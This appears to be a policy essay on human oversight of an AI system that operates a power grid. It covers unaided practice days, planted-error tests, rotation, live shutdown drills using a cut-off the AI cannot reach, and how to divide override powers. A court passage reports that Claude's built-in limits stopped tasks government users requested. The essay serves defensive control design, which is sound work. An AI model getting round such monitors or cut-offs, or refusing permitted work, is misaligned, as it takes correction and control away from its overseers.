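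Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying was a better predictor of performance on a manual approach than total flying experience. The study was observational, so keener pilots may simply have both flown more and performed better. Gan and Gan also cite research showing that pilots who rely on automation retain their aircraft-handling skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. An unaided day on the grid should therefore exclude the AI system's forecasts and its ranking of alarms, so that operators practise diagnosis as well as switching.

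The test should use cases like those the crew would face in a real failure. An AI system may fail because conditions have become unlike anything it was trained on, and the crew would then face unfamiliar conditions too. Part of the test therefore has to take place in a simulator, where the crew can face conditions such as an ice storm.

Unaided days are likely to remain official policy after people have stopped doing them properly. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was not in a good position to determine how often pilots did so. The grid company should therefore log who ran what on each unaided day, for how long, and with which tools switched off.

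Customers may reasonably object that practice puts their electricity at risk. The AI system could monitor the lines in the background and take back control if one came close to its limit. Any session in which this happens should count as failed, or the crew will learn to rely on the system stepping in.

### Staying alert on ordinary days

On the other 212 working days, the operators supervise the AI system, and their attention may lapse long before their skill does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists remedies, five of which suit the grid particularly well.

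| Remedy | Best evidence so far | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Short experiments with decision aids | That it still works after years of use |
| Planted errors | Routine use in airport baggage screening | That it keeps overseers of AI agents alert |
| Rotation | Time limits for baggage screeners, on thin evidence | How long someone can supervise AI well |
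| Practice without AI | Observational studies and rules in aviation | How much practice overseers of AI need |
| Separating overseers from people who gain by approval | Long use in financial auditing | That it catches more of an AI system's errors |

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi collected these ideas from earlier research and did not run experiments. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for less information as the stakes rise and whether an agent's writing becomes more confident as its reviewers tire, and they mark both ideas as new. The review of network agents found no long-term study focused mainly on the people who oversee a working AI agent. The case for using all these remedies with AI therefore rests on other kinds of work.

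People tend to stick close to an AI system's answer once they have seen it, so it may help to have them judge first. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it, or ask for it. They also liked these requirements less, so users may press to have them removed.

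Grid operators could not do this for every decision, but they could do it for two or three a shift. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that people should have to give a reason for agreeing with the AI as well as for disagreeing, and that auditors should check a sample of the agreements. If only disagreement requires an explanation, people can avoid the extra work by approving.

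**Planted errors.** Airports project images of fake weapons onto the X-rays of about 1–4% of bags and immediately tell screeners whether they caught them. This measures performance and keeps threats common enough that screeners still expect them. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports an experiment in which people watching simulated security cameras missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours.

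In a test of grid operators, a planted error might be a recommendation to overload a line. If an operator approved it, separate software would stop it from reaching the equipment. If the operators caught 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could be from about 67% to 89%, at 95% confidence, so the test would not show that they meet a 70% standard. Catching 160 of 200 would narrow the range to between 74% and 85%, which would show that they meet the standard.

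The company also has to count false alarms, because an operator who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Gan and Gan recommend a standard measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound decisions rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A crew that catches 80% of errors but rejects 20% of sound decisions scores 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. A crew that catches 50% of errors and rejects 5% of sound decisions scores 0 + 1.64 = 1.64. The two crews are about equally good at telling errors from sound decisions, although the first looks far better if nobody counts false alarms.

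Operators may learn to recognise planted errors, which would make the scores meaningless. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff. They suggest responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining.

**Rotation.** *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the European Union limits baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, and that little is known about how their performance changes over time. The grid company would therefore have to find its own limit by comparing how many planted errors operators catch early and late in a shift.

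Under separation, an operator who approves the AI system's plans should not receive a bonus for the money those plans save. This is easy to arrange on a power grid but much harder when a programmer oversees an agent doing the programmer's own work.

### Shutting the system off for real

The crew can also use some of the unaided days to test the controls. Once a month, they would disconnect the AI system from one district and run that district by hand for a shift. They should use the real cut-off, which should be a device the AI system cannot reach rather than a command telling it to stand down. Staff at the substations would then confirm that the equipment responds to the crew and no longer receives the AI system's commands.

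After five years without a failure, the company would have 60 successful tests. It could be 95% confident that the takeover fails less than once in 20 attempts (0.95^60 is about 5%). But if a new model arrives every six months, each model gets only six tests, and six successes rule out only failure rates above about 40%. The cut-off should work the same way whichever model is running, so that results from successive models can be combined.

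The crew can run the grid less efficiently than the AI system did, keeping more power stations in reserve, loading the lines less heavily and postponing maintenance. Gan and Gan calculate the value of similar caution for an organisation that has lost its automated checker. In their most exposed example, if staff hold back 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%, with no extra skill.

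An inspector could choose the dates of the tests, including some in winter, and keep the districts small enough for a failed test to do little harm.

### Paying for practice and inspecting it

At €500 a day, 320 days of practice cost €160,000 a year. The company could pay for this out of a fixed charge on electricity bills that managers may not spend on anything else, or out of a perpetual fund of €8 million earning 2% after inflation.

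An inspector from outside the company would visit without notice at least once a year. The inspector would count the operators who had practised in the past 90 days and watch a crew take over a district. During the visit, a shift leader should have to stop the AI system without phoning a manager. The inspector would also find out what had happened to anyone who had stopped the system since the last visit, because operators will not stop it if a colleague has lost a promotion for doing so.

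The most likely failure is that an inspection has no consequences. If a crew fails an inspection, the regulator could limit the AI system to the districts the crew can run by hand until the crew passes. The company would then lose money every week it delayed retraining. The regulator should also publish each result by a fixed date.

### Who should hold the override

An override can also be misused, so it matters who has it. The operators, the grid company, the AI developer and the government could all claim it.

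American courts have been considering how much influence a developer may keep over its models. When Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military uses of Claude, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. It also said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

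A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation made under a different law. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The Pentagon could also test each new model before using it. The judge concluded that the government had punished the company for its criticism.

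The appeals court read the law as not requiring bad intent. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, the majority considered what Anthropic does, not why. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law for hostile actors who use deception, and warned that the majority's reading would make a risk of any contractor willing and able to enforce its contractual limits. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

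The dispute involves two dangers. A customer with full control of an AI system can misuse it, and the developer's limits are one defence against that. But a developer that can refuse has power over a public service without having been elected to run it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. The day before, the company had said that it had never objected to particular operations, and that the military makes military decisions.

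A remote off switch would give the developer of the grid's AI system far more power than Anthropic had over the Pentagon's copy of Claude. If the same model ran 30 grids, a few employees or someone with one stolen password could disrupt all of them. Without remote access, however, the developer could not quickly correct a dangerous flaw. It would have to warn each grid's crew and rely on them to act. This drawback is smaller if the crews are trained and the contract requires the developer to warn them at once.

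The grid could reduce these dangers by dividing up the powers:

- Any operator on duty can stop the AI system and return a district to manual control.
- Two people must agree to an order that cuts off customers.
- The regulator can suspend a model on every grid but cannot tell it what to do.
- The developer can supply a new version, which the grid company tests before using.

Air traffic control is a similar example. Gaube and colleagues describe an arrangement in which front-line controllers can immediately override or ignore an AI recommendation in their own sector. Controllers and their supervisors can also disable a malfunctioning system.

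Letting one person stop the system alone leads to more unnecessary stops. Suppose two operators are on watch, and each would stop the system in 80% of real faults and 1% of harmless alarms. There are 50 harmless alarms a year. A real fault happens once in ten years and costs €100 million if nobody stops the system.

| Who can stop the system | Real faults missed | Unnecessary stops | Yearly cost if a stop costs €0.5 million | Yearly cost if a stop costs €5 million |
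|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either operator alone | 4% | 1 a year | €0.9 million | €5.9 million |
| Only both together | 36% | 1 in 200 years | €3.6 million | €3.9 million |

If stopping the system does little harm, either operator should be able to order a stop. If stopping it does a lot of harm, it is better to require both operators to agree. A stop does little harm when a practised crew can take over smoothly, so manual skill also makes it safer to give many people the power to override. Two operators looking at the same misleading screen would often make the same mistake, which would reduce the difference between requiring one operator and requiring both.

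Deliberate misuse follows a similar pattern. If each of the 40 operators had a 0.1% chance of turning malicious in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 4%. The chance of two doing so independently would be less than 0.1%, though one might recruit or deceive another. After a malicious stop, a crew could still run the grid, but a malicious order could black out a city, so it makes sense to require a second person for the order and not for the stop.

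Governments can abuse an override as well. A regulator with the power to direct the AI system could cut off a rebellious region without any operator's cooperation. Allowing the regulator only to suspend the system preserves a way to correct a bad model without letting the regulator direct the system.

This division would not suit every AI system. Fewer people should be able to order a stop where stopping is dangerous or hard to reverse, as it might be when a surgical robot is partway through an operation.

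### What competition would strip out first

A company under pressure to cut costs would probably cut the unaided days first. They take 3.6% of its operators' time, and in most years they don't visibly prevent anything. Judging first would go next, because it slows daily work and users dislike it. The company would then limit live shutdown tests to the easiest districts. The incident lessons and written records would last longest because they are cheap, and for a while they would make the programme look intact.

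A company also has less reason to keep these practices if other people bear most of the harm. Gan and Gan compare two organisations that use the same automated checker. One pays for all the damage from errors, and the other pays for 30%. When the checker first fails, the organisation that pays for all the damage catches 50% of errors, while the other catches 23%. A grid company is likely to resemble the second organisation, since a blackout costs its customers much more than it costs the company in lost sales.

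Making companies pay for all the damage would help but might not be enough. In the same model, an organisation that bears the full cost still lets its skill decline if its checker is good and rarely fails. Gan and Gan therefore discuss a minimum standard for what people can do without the checker. A requirement that people be able to catch half of all errors unaided adds about 15% to costs for the organisation with the best checker. It adds nothing for those with the two weaker checkers, because they already keep enough skill.

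Such a standard would protect careful companies from being undercut if it applied to all their competitors. Gan and Gan suggest three elements modelled on the rules for reactor operators: a minimum amount of unaided work, a regular test without the AI, and supervised practice for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors people must be able to catch rather than on a number of hours, which would make it harder to meet with a token exercise.

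European law does not yet ensure that a human fallback works. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until the AI Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027, any assurance of this will have to come from contracts. A city that buys electricity or AI services could already require the unaided test in its contracts and make part of the payment depend on passing it.

Electricity grids are a favourable case because most are regulated monopolies that can pass the cost on to their customers. A software company that gave its programmers eight days a year without AI would have no such protection, and a rival in another country might ignore the rule. Lawmakers could start with services such as electricity, water and hospitals, where a failure does the most harm and foreign competition is weakest.
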